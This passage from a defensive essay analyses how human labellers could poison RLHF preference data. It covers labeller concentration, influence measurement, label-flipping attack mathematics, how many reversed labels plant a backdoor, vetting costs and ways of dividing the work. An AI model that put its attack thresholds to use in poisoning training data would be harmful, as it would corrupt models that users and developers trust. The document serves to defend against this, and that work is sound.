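Public datasets rarely include the identity codes needed to calculate these figures. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, obtained the codes for three datasets used to test language understanding. People wrote the questions or sentences in these datasets and supplied the answers. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, while OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions.

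The last column of the table is calculated from the published shares. It assumes the work was divided as evenly as those shares allow, so the true figures are probably lower.

| Dataset | Labellers | Largest share | Share of the top five | Equivalent number of equal labellers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 380 | 9.6% | 22% | 67 |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 17.1% | 70% | 10 |
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 24% | 53% | 12 |
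| InstructGPT comparisons | About 40 | Not published | Not published | 40 |
| HH-RLHF | Not published | Not published | Not published | 31 |

One person wrote nearly a quarter of OpenBookQA. Such a large share can affect a model's behaviour, because the model can learn to recognise the writer. Geva and colleagues trained BERT, a language model widely used at the time, to identify the five most productive writers in each dataset from their text alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for those in CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the largest contributor to OpenBookQA. It scored below 0.5 for the MNLI writers, who had smaller shares.

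The model also answered more accurately when the researchers added a code to each question identifying its writer. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The gain on CommonsenseQA was less than two points and could have been due to chance. These results are most relevant to projects in which labellers write prompts or answers, because a labeller who only marks which answer is better leaves fewer traces in the data.

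The HH-RLHF labellers did write prompts. When Anthropic evaluated its most productive crowdworkers, roughly 20 of them had supplied about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. If the same average applied to the 42,000 harmlessness comparisons in the first batch of data, each of these workers supplied about 1,700 of them. That is about twice as many as Sanderson and colleagues used to plant a reliable backdoor in a small model using DPO, and not far below the 2,100 that Rando and Tramèr needed for reinforcement learning. This is only a rough estimate, because Bai and colleagues did not publish individual shares and the workforce changed during the project. Still, one person could plausibly have had enough labels, and the right kind of access, to carry out a published attack.

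The InstructGPT researchers kept their labelling team to about 40 contractors to make communication easier. If the contractors had shared the work equally, each would have labelled about 2.5% of the comparisons. To save money, the researchers collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons.

These figures date from 2019 and 2022. Anthropic and OpenAI give no labeller counts for their current models, so it is unclear whether preference data has since become more or less concentrated among a few labellers.

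### Training without one labeller

A share measures how much of the dataset someone controls, but a model may depend heavily on some labels and hardly at all on others. To measure the dependence directly, the developer removes one labeller's data, trains again and compares the results:

influence of labeller j = f(model trained on all labels) − f(model trained without j's labels).

Here f is any measurable behaviour, such as how often the model recommends an unsafe dose on a set of trusted test questions. A targeted change will show up only if f measures the model's behaviour on the targeted subject.

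In the illustrative dataset, testing everyone in this way would take 251 training runs, one with all the labels and 250 that each leave out one labeller. Starting with the ten people who label dose comparisons would reduce this to 11. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) points out that the measured influence of an example can change significantly with the random seed, which sets the model's starting values or the order of the data. The developer therefore has to repeat both kinds of run with several seeds and check that the difference between them is larger than the ordinary variation between seeds. The difference will often be too small to pass this check for a labeller with 0.4% of the labels.

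In a related design, Geva and colleagues trained a model without one person's examples, tested it on those examples, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. For OpenBookQA, the model did about as well on questions by the largest contributor, who wrote 24% of the dataset, as on random questions. It did 13.5 points worse on questions by someone who wrote 7.8%. A person's share of the dataset was therefore a poor guide to how much worse the model did on their questions when it hadn't trained on any of their work.

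The losses were larger when the researchers held out groups of five people who had each written little. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell in all five groups, by between 12 and 23 points. Some of these groups wrote only 40 or 50 questions in total, so the individual figures are imprecise. To check whether some writers set harder questions, the researchers moved between 10% and 30% of the top contributors' examples into the training data. In the two smaller datasets, accuracy on the rest rose rapidly, by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the model had not learned those writers' habits before. The effect on MNLI was marginal.

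The InstructGPT researchers divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the preferences of four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers in the group left out 69.6% of the time. Honest labellers on this project evidently had similar enough preferences that a reward model trained without a fifth of them could predict that fifth's preferences almost as well as the others'.

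However, both tests measure how well a model predicts people it has not seen, not how much those people would have changed its behaviour towards everyone else. Both also involve labels given in good faith, and removing those gives little indication of what would happen if the same person reversed them. A developer can simulate that by reversing a labeller's preferences in a copy of the dataset and training on it. This gives a better idea of the damage she could do than removing her labels, which measures her actual influence.

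Testing labellers one at a time can also miss the influence of a group. If ten labellers give the same kind of answer on doses, removing one of them may not change the model, because the other nine still supply the pattern, even though removing all ten could change it greatly. Where several labellers come from the same supplier or work under the same manager, the developer should also test them together.

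### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of leaving out an example without training again. They measure how the finished model would respond to a tiny change in the weight of that example. For an example i and a behaviour f, the influence function is

I(i) = −(gradient of f) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on i).

The last gradient describes how the example pushes on the model's internal numbers. H here is the Hessian, not the concentration index. It is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss on the whole dataset curves as those numbers change. Where the loss curves sharply, the rest of the data holds the model in place, so the example can move it only a little. The first gradient converts that movement into a change in f. In a dataset of n examples, leaving one out changes its weight by −1/n, so the estimated effect on f is −I(i)/n. Adding these estimates for all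 of a labeller's examples gives the estimated effect of leaving out that labeller's work.

The difficult part is H⁻¹, because the Hessian of a large model is far too big to calculate. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) approximated H⁻¹ and compressed the gradients. Their reward model was based on Llama-3-8B, but they trained only a small set of added parameters. Compression reduced the gradient for each comparison from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which would reduce storage for the illustrative dataset from 16 terabytes to about 26 gigabytes.

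Min and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF. In one test, they reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers. In another, they reversed 4.2% to favour flattering ones. For each test, they calculated how much each training label worsened the reward model's performance on a small validation set of comparisons without the bias. The method identified the reversed labels better than several outlier-detection methods and better than asking GPT-4o.

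What the method can find depends on the validation set. A set that favours concise answers exposes labels that reward length, but it may not help find labels that reward false claims about medicines. To measure influence on the model's answers about doses, the developer would need comparisons of such answers made by people it trusts. Anyone who could alter the validation set could make a harmful label look useful.

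Reviewers checked 100 of the comparisons that the method flagged in the original data, with no added reversals, and judged 47 to be mislabelled. Even a random sample would contain many disputed labels, because Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. A high influence score is a reason to check a label, and is not evidence that anyone gave it dishonestly.

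The estimates have known errors. The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum of a loss that curves upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that large models seldom meet these conditions, because developers rarely train them to convergence and their loss can be flat or curve downwards in places. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) says that influence functions approximate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response. This is roughly how a finished model would change if the developer made it fit one example less closely while keeping its other predictions near their current values. A high score therefore may not predict how much the model would change if the developer retrained it from scratch.

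Adding up the scores for one labeller's examples introduces a further error. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples usually have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. A labeller who always favours the same company, or the same unsafe dose, produces related examples, so the sum is likely to understate her influence. It seems safest to use influence functions to choose which labellers or groups to examine by retraining, and to measure the effect with the retrained models.

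### Why some labels weigh more than others

For a simplified form of DPO, a developer can work out how much a reversed label could matter before training begins. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies log-linear models, which describe each answer by a fixed list of numbers, called features, and learn only a weight for each feature. Reversing the label on a comparison between answers A and B changes the training gradient by

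± β × (features of A − features of B),

where the sign depends on the original label and β is the constant that holds DPO close to its starting model. The change is fixed whatever the model has learned, and its size does not even depend on which answer the labeller chose, so the developer can calculate it before anyone labels the item.

A false label has much more effect when the two answers being compared differ greatly than when they are nearly the same, because the features of similar answers almost cancel. Two labellers with 400 comparisons each can therefore have different influence, depending on the items they received.

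The expression also explains why removing an honest labeller's data can underestimate the influence she could have. If the model already gives her choice a probability of 73%, removing that label changes the gradient by 27% of the amount above, while reversing it changes the gradient by the full amount, or 3.7 times as much. At 95%, reversal has 20 times the effect of removal. A leave-one-out test will therefore show little influence for labellers whose choices are easy to predict, even though they could do considerable damage by reversing their labels.

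The combined effect of many reversals depends on whether they push in the same direction. If 400 reversals each shifted the gradient by one unit, the total shift would be 400 units if they all pushed the same way, but only 20, the square root of 400, if their directions were unrelated. Comparisons on a single subject are more likely to have similar features, which is another reason to measure shares within subjects.

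A developer can also use these shifts to calculate an upper limit on how far a labeller could move the model's weights. The loss in this simplified setting includes a penalty, of strength λ, for moving the weights away from their starting values. Because of this penalty, reversing a set of labels cannot move the trained weights further than the length of the total shift divided by λ. The paper gives related conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can reach its target. A dataset that fails these conditions may still be safe from such attacks.

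These results do not carry over fully to training a whole language model, because the features change during training and the effect of a reversal generally depends on the model's current state. The paper's larger test on real preferences used only 401 comparisons. A similar fixed shift does apply to reward models that calculate a score from unchanging features, and developers could use it as a rough guide to which comparisons need more than one labeller.

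### What a given number of labels could achieve

Kusaka and colleagues ask which reward models a developer should prepare for if an untrusted person supplies k of the labels. They represent the N labels in a dataset as a list θ of probabilities, one for each comparison, and call the honest list θ₀. It might seem that reversing k labels could produce only the reward models that result from lists within a distance k of θ₀.

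That range is too narrow because different lists can produce the same reward model. In a reward model with a single feature, reversing ten comparisons whose answers differ by 1 on that feature has the same effect as reversing two whose answers differ by 5. Two false labels can therefore produce an outcome that seems to require ten.

To allow for this, Kusaka and colleagues keep only the part of a change in the labels that affects the reward model. If d is the list of changes that remains, the range to prepare for contains every outcome where

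(sum of the squares of the entries in d) / (largest entry in d, ignoring signs) ≤ k.

This range includes every outcome that reversing k labels could produce, and probably some that it could not. In tests on artificial data, the theoretical minimum was a quarter to a third of the estimate of what an attack would require.

The range widens when the reward model has few features relative to the number of comparisons. With n features, the model can respond to label changes in at most n independent ways, however many comparisons there are. With more comparisons per feature, more combinations of labels lead to the same model, so it is more likely that one of them needs only a few reversals. In the artificial data, combinations that needed fewer reversals appeared once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

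On real data, the reduction in reversed labels was modest. The attack by Wang and colleagues makes answers longer by reversing 5% of the labels, and Kusaka and colleagues looked for an equivalent attack that reverses fewer. They tested three models with between 3,072 and 5,120 features. The new attack needed 20% to 30% fewer reversals on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 comparisons, and 8% to 13% fewer on PKU-SafeRLHF, another public dataset, which has 73,907. It needed no fewer on a third dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than the models had features.

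The attack that needed fewer reversals was also weaker on HH-RLHF. With the smallest model, it needed 30% fewer, but the increase in length fell from 55% to 27%. The other two models kept more of the effect.

The theory makes several idealised assumptions. It lets the attacker adjust the probability of each label by any amount, whereas a real labeller can only choose one answer or the other. It assumes the attacker knows how the reward model is built and that training finds the best possible fit to the labels. The main results also assume fixed features. When training can change the features, the theoretical minimum can be much lower, but Kusaka and colleagues consider that figure too pessimistic for practical use.

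Most importantly, the attacker in this theory can choose any k labels in the dataset, whereas a real labeller can alter only the ones assigned to her, which may not include the comparisons that matter most. In the illustrative dataset, reversing 5% of the labels takes 13 labellers, and an attack that needed 30% fewer labels would take nine. Even an attacker with full knowledge of the dataset would need far more than the 400 labels that one person supplies.

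## Vetting labellers and what it costs

Measuring a labeller's influence shows how much damage they could do, but not how likely they are to do it. Developers vet labellers to keep out people who would mislabel on purpose and to know who is behind each account. Most individual checks are cheap, but they are better at exposing false identities and poor work than at revealing intent.

### Why a labeller might mislabel on purpose

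The usual motives for insider sabotage are money, grievance, ideology and coercion. A credit check may show that an applicant is short of money, but no pre-hire check can detect a grievance that develops later.

Many labellers have reason to feel aggrieved. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the trade union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, found median pay of $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. A Sama worker in Nairobi told Arends that she earned about $230 a month before tax. Sama made her and more than 1,000 colleagues redundant in April 2026. She said that managers had earlier threatened to "deal with" whoever had told journalists about the work. None of this is evidence that anyone retaliated by mislabelling.

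Some labellers also object to the technology itself. In the same US survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 74% were concerned that it would help spread disinformation.

At least one labeller claims to have sabotaged training. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes an anonymous contractor who has worked on models for several companies and felt guilty about the work at first. The contractor reported sometimes deliberately picking the worst answer, and at other times paying no attention and picking at random. In a longer quotation in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, the contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too, but said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse".

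Only the choices meant to sabotage training count as deliberate mislabelling, since picking at random out of indifference is neglect. The account is anonymous and includes no evidence of an effect on any model, so it is not a confirmed case. If it is true, a paid labeller attempted sabotage without anyone recruiting them to do it, and an identity or criminal record check would probably have found nothing wrong.

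There is less evidence of coercion. A labeller who works illegally on someone else's account would be easy to blackmail, but the investigations into account sharing described below report no such case.

### Do criminals recruit labellers?

Criminals advertise for insiders. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises a study by Intel 471, a company that monitors criminal forums. Of the 85 records it analysed, 45 were attempts to recruit. Transport companies appeared in 19 of the leads, technology companies in 17 and telecommunications companies in 15. Some recruiters wanted people to apply for jobs at a chosen company so that they could misuse their access once hired. Vetting during hiring might stop this kind of plan.

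Bribes can be far larger than a labeller's pay. Hackread's *Insiders Offered Cash by Cybercriminals to Bypass Company Security* reports that the security company Check Point found adverts offering employees of cloud services up to $10,000. The adverts also mentioned Accenture and Genpact, two large outsourcing firms.

None of these findings involves data labelling. The recruiters wanted customer records, account resets, fraudulent payments and diverted parcels. Bribes known to have worked had similar targets. According to Digital Journal, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase revealed in 2025 that criminals had bribed its employees to leak information about its users.

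TrendAI, which sells security products, predicts in *What Cybercriminals Look For in Corporate Insiders* that AI companies will be the next valuable target. It expects criminals to want trained models, private training data and privileged access, but does not mention altered labels.

Two of the markets that TrendAI describes resemble paid mislabelling. Parcel workers take money to record false deliveries, and insiders at review sites take money to delete bad reviews. In both cases, the buyer pays to falsify a record that other people trust. False labels are probably harder to sell, because the buyer would have to wait for a new model and might never learn whether the labels had affected it, whereas someone who pays to have a review deleted can see straight away whether it has gone.

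Counts of adverts are also a poor measure of the threat. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are recruiting the people who hold cloud logins* reports that Intel 471 found 41 posts about insiders in 2025, 19 of them seeking one. Much of the recruitment happens in private channels, so the true number is probably higher, but many adverts may attract no one.

### Seven kinds of check

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) vets people for government departments. DCSA (2025) lists its charges from 1 October 2026, which give an idea of what these checks cost. A private developer would have to buy its checks elsewhere and might pay more or less.

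To check identity, the developer or its supplier compares an identity document with the applicant's face and confirms a phone number and address. This catches invented names and stolen documents, but not a real person who passes the check and then gives the account to someone else. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency charges $6 to check citizenship and immigration records. Labelling platforms automate most of the identity check, so it causes little delay.

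**Work history.** Contacting former employers and professional bodies can expose false qualifications, which matters when only a pharmacist or doctor can judge an answer. It is less useful for people who have only done freelance work online, and a genuine qualification doesn't prove that someone is honest. DCSA charges $16 to confirm a lawyer's licence, $275 to search a record in person and $424 to interview someone who knows the applicant. The delay depends on how quickly the people contacted reply.

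Suppliers may vet their own staff and their labellers differently. Under its *Personnel, Applicant, and Candidate Privacy Policy* (2024), Scale AI may collect references and background checks on its own staff and applicants. Separate policies cover the freelancers who label data through its platforms, so this one does not show what checks they undergo.

In a **skills test**, applicants label a set of sample items, and the developer compares their answers with its own. This removes people who cannot do the work, but a competent saboteur can pass by answering honestly. The main drawback is the time it takes. A two-hour test would cost $30 at the $15 an hour that US workers typically reported, plus marking. The wait to join can be longer than the test. Inc.'s *‘It’s a Scam.’ Accusations of Mass Non-Payment Grow Against Scale AI’s Subsidiary* describes complaints in 2024 that joining Outlier,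 Scale AI's platform for freelance labellers, took days.

A **background check** looks for criminal convictions and sometimes for debt. DCSA charges $18 for a fingerprint check, $12 for a credit record and $48 for a state's criminal records. Its lightest full investigation, Tier 1, costs $197. DCSA adds $990 when an investigation must cover another country. These checks can find people with a history of fraud, but they miss anyone who has never been caught. Debt is a particularly weak warning sign in this workforce, because 86% of the US workers surveyed were worried about meeting their financial commitments.

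During probation, new labellers work on low-risk items, and experienced colleagues check more of their work than usual. This catches careless labellers and impatient saboteurs, but not a saboteur who waits until probation ends. If a colleague repeats a new labeller's first 50 comparisons at three minutes each, the check takes two and a half hours and costs $37.50 at $15 an hour. Hiding questions with known answers among the ordinary work would reduce the cost.

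**Repeated checks.** DCSA monitors official records for new problems at $83.40 a year per person. Labelling companies focus more on who is working and how. Futurism reports that contractors for Mercor have to install time-tracking software, and the Sama worker in Nairobi checked in for each shift with a biometric scan. Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* reports that, under terms it published in August 2026, Outlier takes a screenshot about once a minute on certain projects. Such checks can show that a different person is using an account or that a labeller is copying answers from a chatbot, but not whether a labeller believes the answer she selects.

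**Security clearance.** In the United States, access to Top Secret information requires a Tier 5 investigation. HigherGov's *Tier 5 Background Investigation Support Services*, a government contract listing, says that investigators examine a person's employment, finances, criminal record and foreign contacts to judge their trustworthiness and loyalty. DCSA charges $5,890 for the initial investigation and $3,230 to repeat it later. DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources* shows that the initial price has risen by a third since the 2024 financial year, but is only about 5% higher than in 2018. The process often takes months. This is the only one of the seven checks that directly considers foreign pressure and loyalty, but it still relies mainly on the person's past behaviour.

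The totals below apply the official prices to the illustrative dataset. They exclude processing fees, which add $11 to $90 when a customer orders certain checks separately.

| Check | Per person | Ten dose labellers | All 250 labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship and immigration records | $6 | $60 | $1,500 |
| Fingerprints | $18 | $180 | $4,500 |
| State criminal records | $48 | $480 | $12,000 |
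| Monitoring of records, per year | $83.40 | $834 | $20,850 |
| Tier 1 investigation | $197 | $1,970 | $49,250 |
| Tier 5 investigation | $5,890 | $58,900 | $1,472,500 |

At three minutes per comparison and $15 an hour, labelling the whole dataset would cost $75,000. Full clearance for every labeller would cost almost 20 times as much.

Clearance is easier to justify when the work lasts for years and the material is secret. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite images for the armed forces and intelligence services. NGA (2024) describes Sequoia as its largest data labelling project to date, with orders possible for up to seven years. The agency chose Enabled Intelligence as the contractor in September 2025, and NGA's *Contract Announcements* gives a spending limit of $708.3 million. According to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708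 million AI training contract*, the labels will help computer vision systems distinguish between objects.

Labellers who see classified images need a clearance. A Tier 5 investigation costs about $840 a year when spread over seven years, a modest addition to a full-time salary. The $708.3 million is a limit on spending for the labelling itself, so it is a poor guide to how much of the budget goes on vetting.

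### Sold accounts, false locations and undeclared AI use

The best-documented failures of vetting involve people who lied to earn money. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigated a black market in accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. Outlier pays people in rich countries more for the same work, so a worker in Kenya can earn more by appearing to live in Spain or Canada.

The seller finds a resident of the richer country who will lend a name, a phone number and an identity document. The seller then opens the account through a residential proxy, a service that routes internet traffic through an ordinary home connection in that country. The resident uploads the document and passes on the code the platform texts them. Once the platform approves the account, the seller can sell it, or the resident can let someone else do the work for a share of the pay.

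AlgorithmWatch's reporters tested parts of this process under false names. A contact with a Kenyan phone number started to open an Outlier account using a Spanish number the reporters had given him. He claimed to prepare ten accounts a day. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for an identity document, so they did not find out whether the account would have passed. Another seller took $100 for an account and never delivered it.

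When the reporters advertised for someone to do the work for 40% of the earnings, one man said that the owner of a Canadian account already gave him 50%. Several workers said they used proxies to hide their location, and some sent images of accounts they had used. Much of this evidence is claims by people trying to sell a service, so it cannot show how common the practice is. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates suspicious accounts.

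Renting an account is fraud but not sabotage, since the person doing the work wants the account to stay open, and one of them said that poor work leads to suspension. But the developer has still vetted the wrong person, and a limit on each labeller's share becomes unreliable because one person may be behind several accounts. One man told the reporters that Outlier had blocked 40 accounts belonging to his team. In the illustrative dataset, anyone who controlled 40 of the 250 accounts would supply 16% of the labels. That is over three times the share that Rando and Tramèr needed to plant a backdoor through reinforcement learning, although their attacker could also write the prompts.

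Labellers who use AI without declaring it are usually taking a shortcut. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said people had lost their work for it. One contractor said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another admitted using AI because they "needed a little boost" and shared what they said was their termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said its contracts forbid the practice and it removes anyone it catches.

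Contractors who reviewed other people's work were told not to use AI-detection software, because it was unreliable. They looked for repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and unusually fast work, and had to judge the overall pattern. They also had to avoid telling labellers what had made them suspicious, so that others could not learn to hide it. Withholding the reasons is sensible, but it makes it harder for a labeller to answer a false accusation.

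These labellers were trying to save effort, not to change the model. They can reduce the value of the data, though, because the developer pays for human judgement and gets another model's answers instead. If many labellers consult the same chatbot, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is right.

### Most rejected applicants would be honest

Even an accurate check will mostly reject honest people if saboteurs are rare. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for labelling work and ten of them intend to sabotage it. A check catches half of the saboteurs and wrongly rejects 2% of everyone else. The results are:

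| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteurs | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Honest applicants | About 200 | About 9,790 | 9,990 |
| Total | About 205 | About 9,795 | 10,000 |

Only about one in 41 rejected applicants is a saboteur, so a developer that treated every rejection as evidence of bad intent would be wrong nearly 98% of the time. The check still reduces the share of saboteurs, from one in 1,000 among all applicants to about one in 1,960 among those who pass.

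If the developer then picks 250 labellers at random from those it accepted, the chance that at least one is a saboteur is about 12%. Without the check, it would have been about 22%.

If the two checks fail independently, a second check of the same quality would reject another two or three saboteurs and nearly 200 more honest people. Independence is unlikely if both checks look for similar things. For example, someone with no criminal record will pass both a fingerprint check and a search of state records. To add much, a second check needs to look for a different kind of evidence.

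The figure of ten saboteurs is invented, and nobody has published a real figure. If there were only one among the 10,000 applicants, the same check would reject about 200 honest people and have an even chance of missing the saboteur. The 50% detection rate is also a generous assumption, since it would be hard to measure how well any of these checks predicts deliberate mislabelling.

### Deciding how much to spend

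A developer should keep adding checks until the next one costs more than the harm it would prevent, or more than another safeguard with the same effect. For a single check, the first condition can be written as

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × R.

Here p is the share of applicants who are saboteurs, d is the share of saboteurs the check catches, and L is the harm a saboteur would do if hired. The price of the check is c, the share of honest applicants it wrongly rejects is f, and the cost of replacing one of those rejected applicants is R.

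Suppose p is 0.001, d is 0.5 and f is 0.02, as above, and replacing an honest applicant costs $500. A $197 check is then worth buying only if each saboteur would otherwise do more than about $414,000 of damage. For an $18 check with the same accuracy, the threshold is about $56,000. A Tier 5 investigation that caught every saboteur but wrongly rejected the same share of honest people would have to prevent $5.9 million of damage per saboteur.

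Whether a single labeller could do that much harm depends on the work. Most of the attack experiments poisoned more labels than one labeller in the illustrative dataset supplies. A saboteur among the ten labellers who judge medicine doses might do much more damage than one who compares the style of emails, so the same check can be worth paying for in the first group but not in the second.

The developer can also save money by testing applicants' skills first and investigating only the 250 it intends to hire. Tier 1 investigations would cost $49,250 for those 250, compared with $1.97 million for all 10,000 applicants.

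The second condition compares vetting with other safeguards. For example, the developer could have a second qualified person label each of the 2,000 dose comparisons, which would take 100 hours at three minutes each. International Business Times reports that some projects for OpenAI pay over $50 an hour. At $50, the extra labels would cost $5,000. Tier 5 investigations of the ten dose labellers would cost nearly 12 times as much.

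A Tier 1 investigation of all ten would be cheaper still, at $1,970, but it would not detect a saboteur with a clean record. A second label offers some protection whatever the first labeller's motive or history, although the developer would also have to pay someone to settle disagreements. Basic identity checks are still necessary, because the second label offers no protection if the same person uses both accounts.

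### Fewer labellers with more influence each

Strict vetting may leave a developer with fewer people to do the same work. If the developer in the example can use only 125 of its 250 labellers, each has to label 800 comparisons instead of 400. Each labeller's share doubles from 0.4% to 0.8%, and the concentration index also doubles. If only five of the ten dose labellers remain, each provides 20% of the labels on doses.

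One saboteur is more dangerous in a smaller group. A single labeller who could also write prompts would control the share of comparisons that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model, whereas the larger group would need two. Controlling the share that Rando and Tramèr needed to corrupt the main model would take seven labellers instead of 13.

Whether the smaller group is safer overall depends on who left. Suppose that saboteurs make up 0.1% of the pool and reverse everything they label. On average, 100 of the 100,000 labels will be false, whether 250 people or 125 do the work. If the check works as well as the one in the example above, the average falls to about 51, and the chance of having any saboteur among the 125 is about 6%. If people leave for reasons unconnected with honesty, such as a long wait for approval, the average stays at 100, because the smaller group is less likely to include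 a saboteur but any who get in can reverse twice as many labels.

The developer can avoid most of this problem by replacing the people it rejects. Replacements are harder to find for subjects in which few people are qualified than for general work, and each labeller already has the most influence in those subjects. It therefore makes sense to recruit and vet extra specialists before the work begins.

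### Objections to vetting

Privacy campaigners argue that labelling platforms already collect too much information. The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports that the European group noyb filed five complaints in four countries on 27 October 2026. Noyb alleges that Outlier makes workers repeatedly submit identity documents and videos of their faces without explaining why, in breach of EU rules on biometric data. It also says that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds.

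Scale AI rejects the allegations. In Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français*, the company says that its workers know about its practices and consent to them, and that it uses standard tools to verify identities and prevent fraud. According to taz's *Beschwerde von Datenschutz-NGOs*, the authorities will probably take at least several months to reach a decision.

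The trade in accounts gives a platform a reason to check faces more than once, because a single check cannot show who uses the account afterwards. But the complaints also cover trackers. Clubic lists some from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook among those that noyb found, and it is hard to see how they would help to identify a labeller.

Consent is also a weak defence when people cannot afford to refuse. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* describes a study of 35 European workers on Outlier, many of whom relied on it for 70% to 100% of their income.

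Collecting identity data to vet labellers creates its own risk. Centrum.cz reports that Outlier may keep this data for up to two years after a worker last uses the service. Futurism reports that contractors sued Mercor after a breach, over the possible exposure of their Social Security numbers and addresses. A developer could limit the risk by checking labellers' faces only before sensitive work, recording that they passed and deleting the video.

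Vetting also excludes honest people. If the check in the example above were applied to all of the more than 900,000 freelancers on Outlier, it would wrongly reject about 18,000 of them. People with few official records, or with an old conviction unrelated to fraud, are likely to fail more often than average. Security clearance is stricter, since the United States normally gives it only to its own citizens. Telling applicants why they failed and letting them appeal would correct some of these mistakes, but limiting expensive checks to the few roles that need them would prevent many more.

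A narrower group of labellers may also produce a model that reflects fewer people's views. The InstructGPT reward models successfully predicted the preferences of unfamiliar labellers, but this may not show that losing some people matters little, because all the labellers on that project had passed the same screening test and may have been unusually similar. The concern is greatest for questions of taste or politics, where honest people give different answers. It matters less for medicine doses, where the developer wants the correct answer and has good reason to limit the work to people who know it.

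Labour organisations would rather improve the conditions that cause grievances. In the US survey, 87% of workers said they were regularly given tasks without enough training. Some platforms also encourage haste. In the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, the DiPLab researcher Thomas Le Bonniec said that Outlier had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, which leaves about seven minutes per task if the worker takes no breaks.

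Better pay would not stop a person who took the job to sabotage the model, and there is no direct evidence of how much it would reduce sabotage by others. But raising pay may be cheap compared with vetting. Labelling the illustrative dataset takes 5,000 hours, so paying everyone an extra dollar an hour would cost $5,000, about a tenth of the price of Tier 1 investigations for all 250 labellers. Fairer pay and more realistic deadlines would also give honest labellers less reason to rush, rent out their accounts or ask a chatbot for the answers.

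## Dividing the work so that no labeller controls an outcome

Vetting will let some dishonest people through, so the developer also needs to limit what any one labeller can do. Segmentation divides the items among labellers so that each can affect only a limited part of the dataset. Overlap is the number of labellers who independently label the same item. Both are easier to plan before the work starts than to add afterwards.

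### Caps and random assignment

The simplest limit is a cap on each person's share of the whole dataset and of each sensitive subject. A subject cap can't be lower than an equal share among the people qualified to label that subject. The illustrative dataset has ten dose labellers, so the cap on that subject can't be lower than 10%. A 5% cap would require 20 qualified people.

Caps can slow a project down. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) point out in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* that when workers decide how much to do, a few eager ones complete an enormous number of tasks. A developer that caps their work has to recruit more people or wait longer. Caps also do little against what Dawson and Polikar call a "multiple adversaries" attack, in which several dishonest labellers each supply a modest number of labels.

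A cap limits how many items a labeller judges, but not which ones. Suppose 500 of the general comparisons in the illustrative dataset mention a particular company. A labeller who could pick her own work might judge 400 of them and stay within her cap. If the software assigned items at random, she would get about two. Random assignment takes almost no effort, and for a narrow target like this one it limits her influence far more than the cap does. It helps less with items about doses, because the software can only choose among the ten people qualified to judge them.

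Some researchers recommend choosing labellers less randomly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes selecting the comparison and the labeller together, so that each label gives as much information as possible about the reward model. This makes sense if every labeller is honest, but a patient insider could earn a good record on easy items and then receive more of the uncertain ones, where her choice matters most.

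### Separating and blinding the labellers

On the HH-RLHF project, the person who wrote a prompt also judged the answers to it. Different people should do these two jobs. If the developer also assigns the judging at random, an insider who writes 400 prompts and has one accomplice among the 250 labellers can expect that accomplice to judge only one or two of them. Honest labellers will judge the rest, and their labels will usually count against the behaviour she wanted to teach.

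Labellers also shouldn't know who else is judging an item, what the others chose or whether anyone has disputed it. The software can show each person a different number for the same item and swap the order of the two answers for some of them, so that a message such as "choose A on item 4,017" is useless. Colluders could still identify an item to each other by quoting its text.

Blinding conflicts with letting labellers discuss difficult items, which is a common way of improving quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes a shared chat room in which labellers could discuss difficult comparisons. Discussion can resolve confusion, but it also lets one persuasive person influence several labels that the developer will later count as independent. A reasonable compromise is to open an item for discussion only after everyone has submitted a label, and to keep the original labels.

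### Three labels and a majority vote

With one label per item, each of the 250 labellers decides the outcome of 400 comparisons. If the developer instead collects three labels per item and uses the majority choice, each labeller judges 1,200 items, for a total of 300,000 labels.

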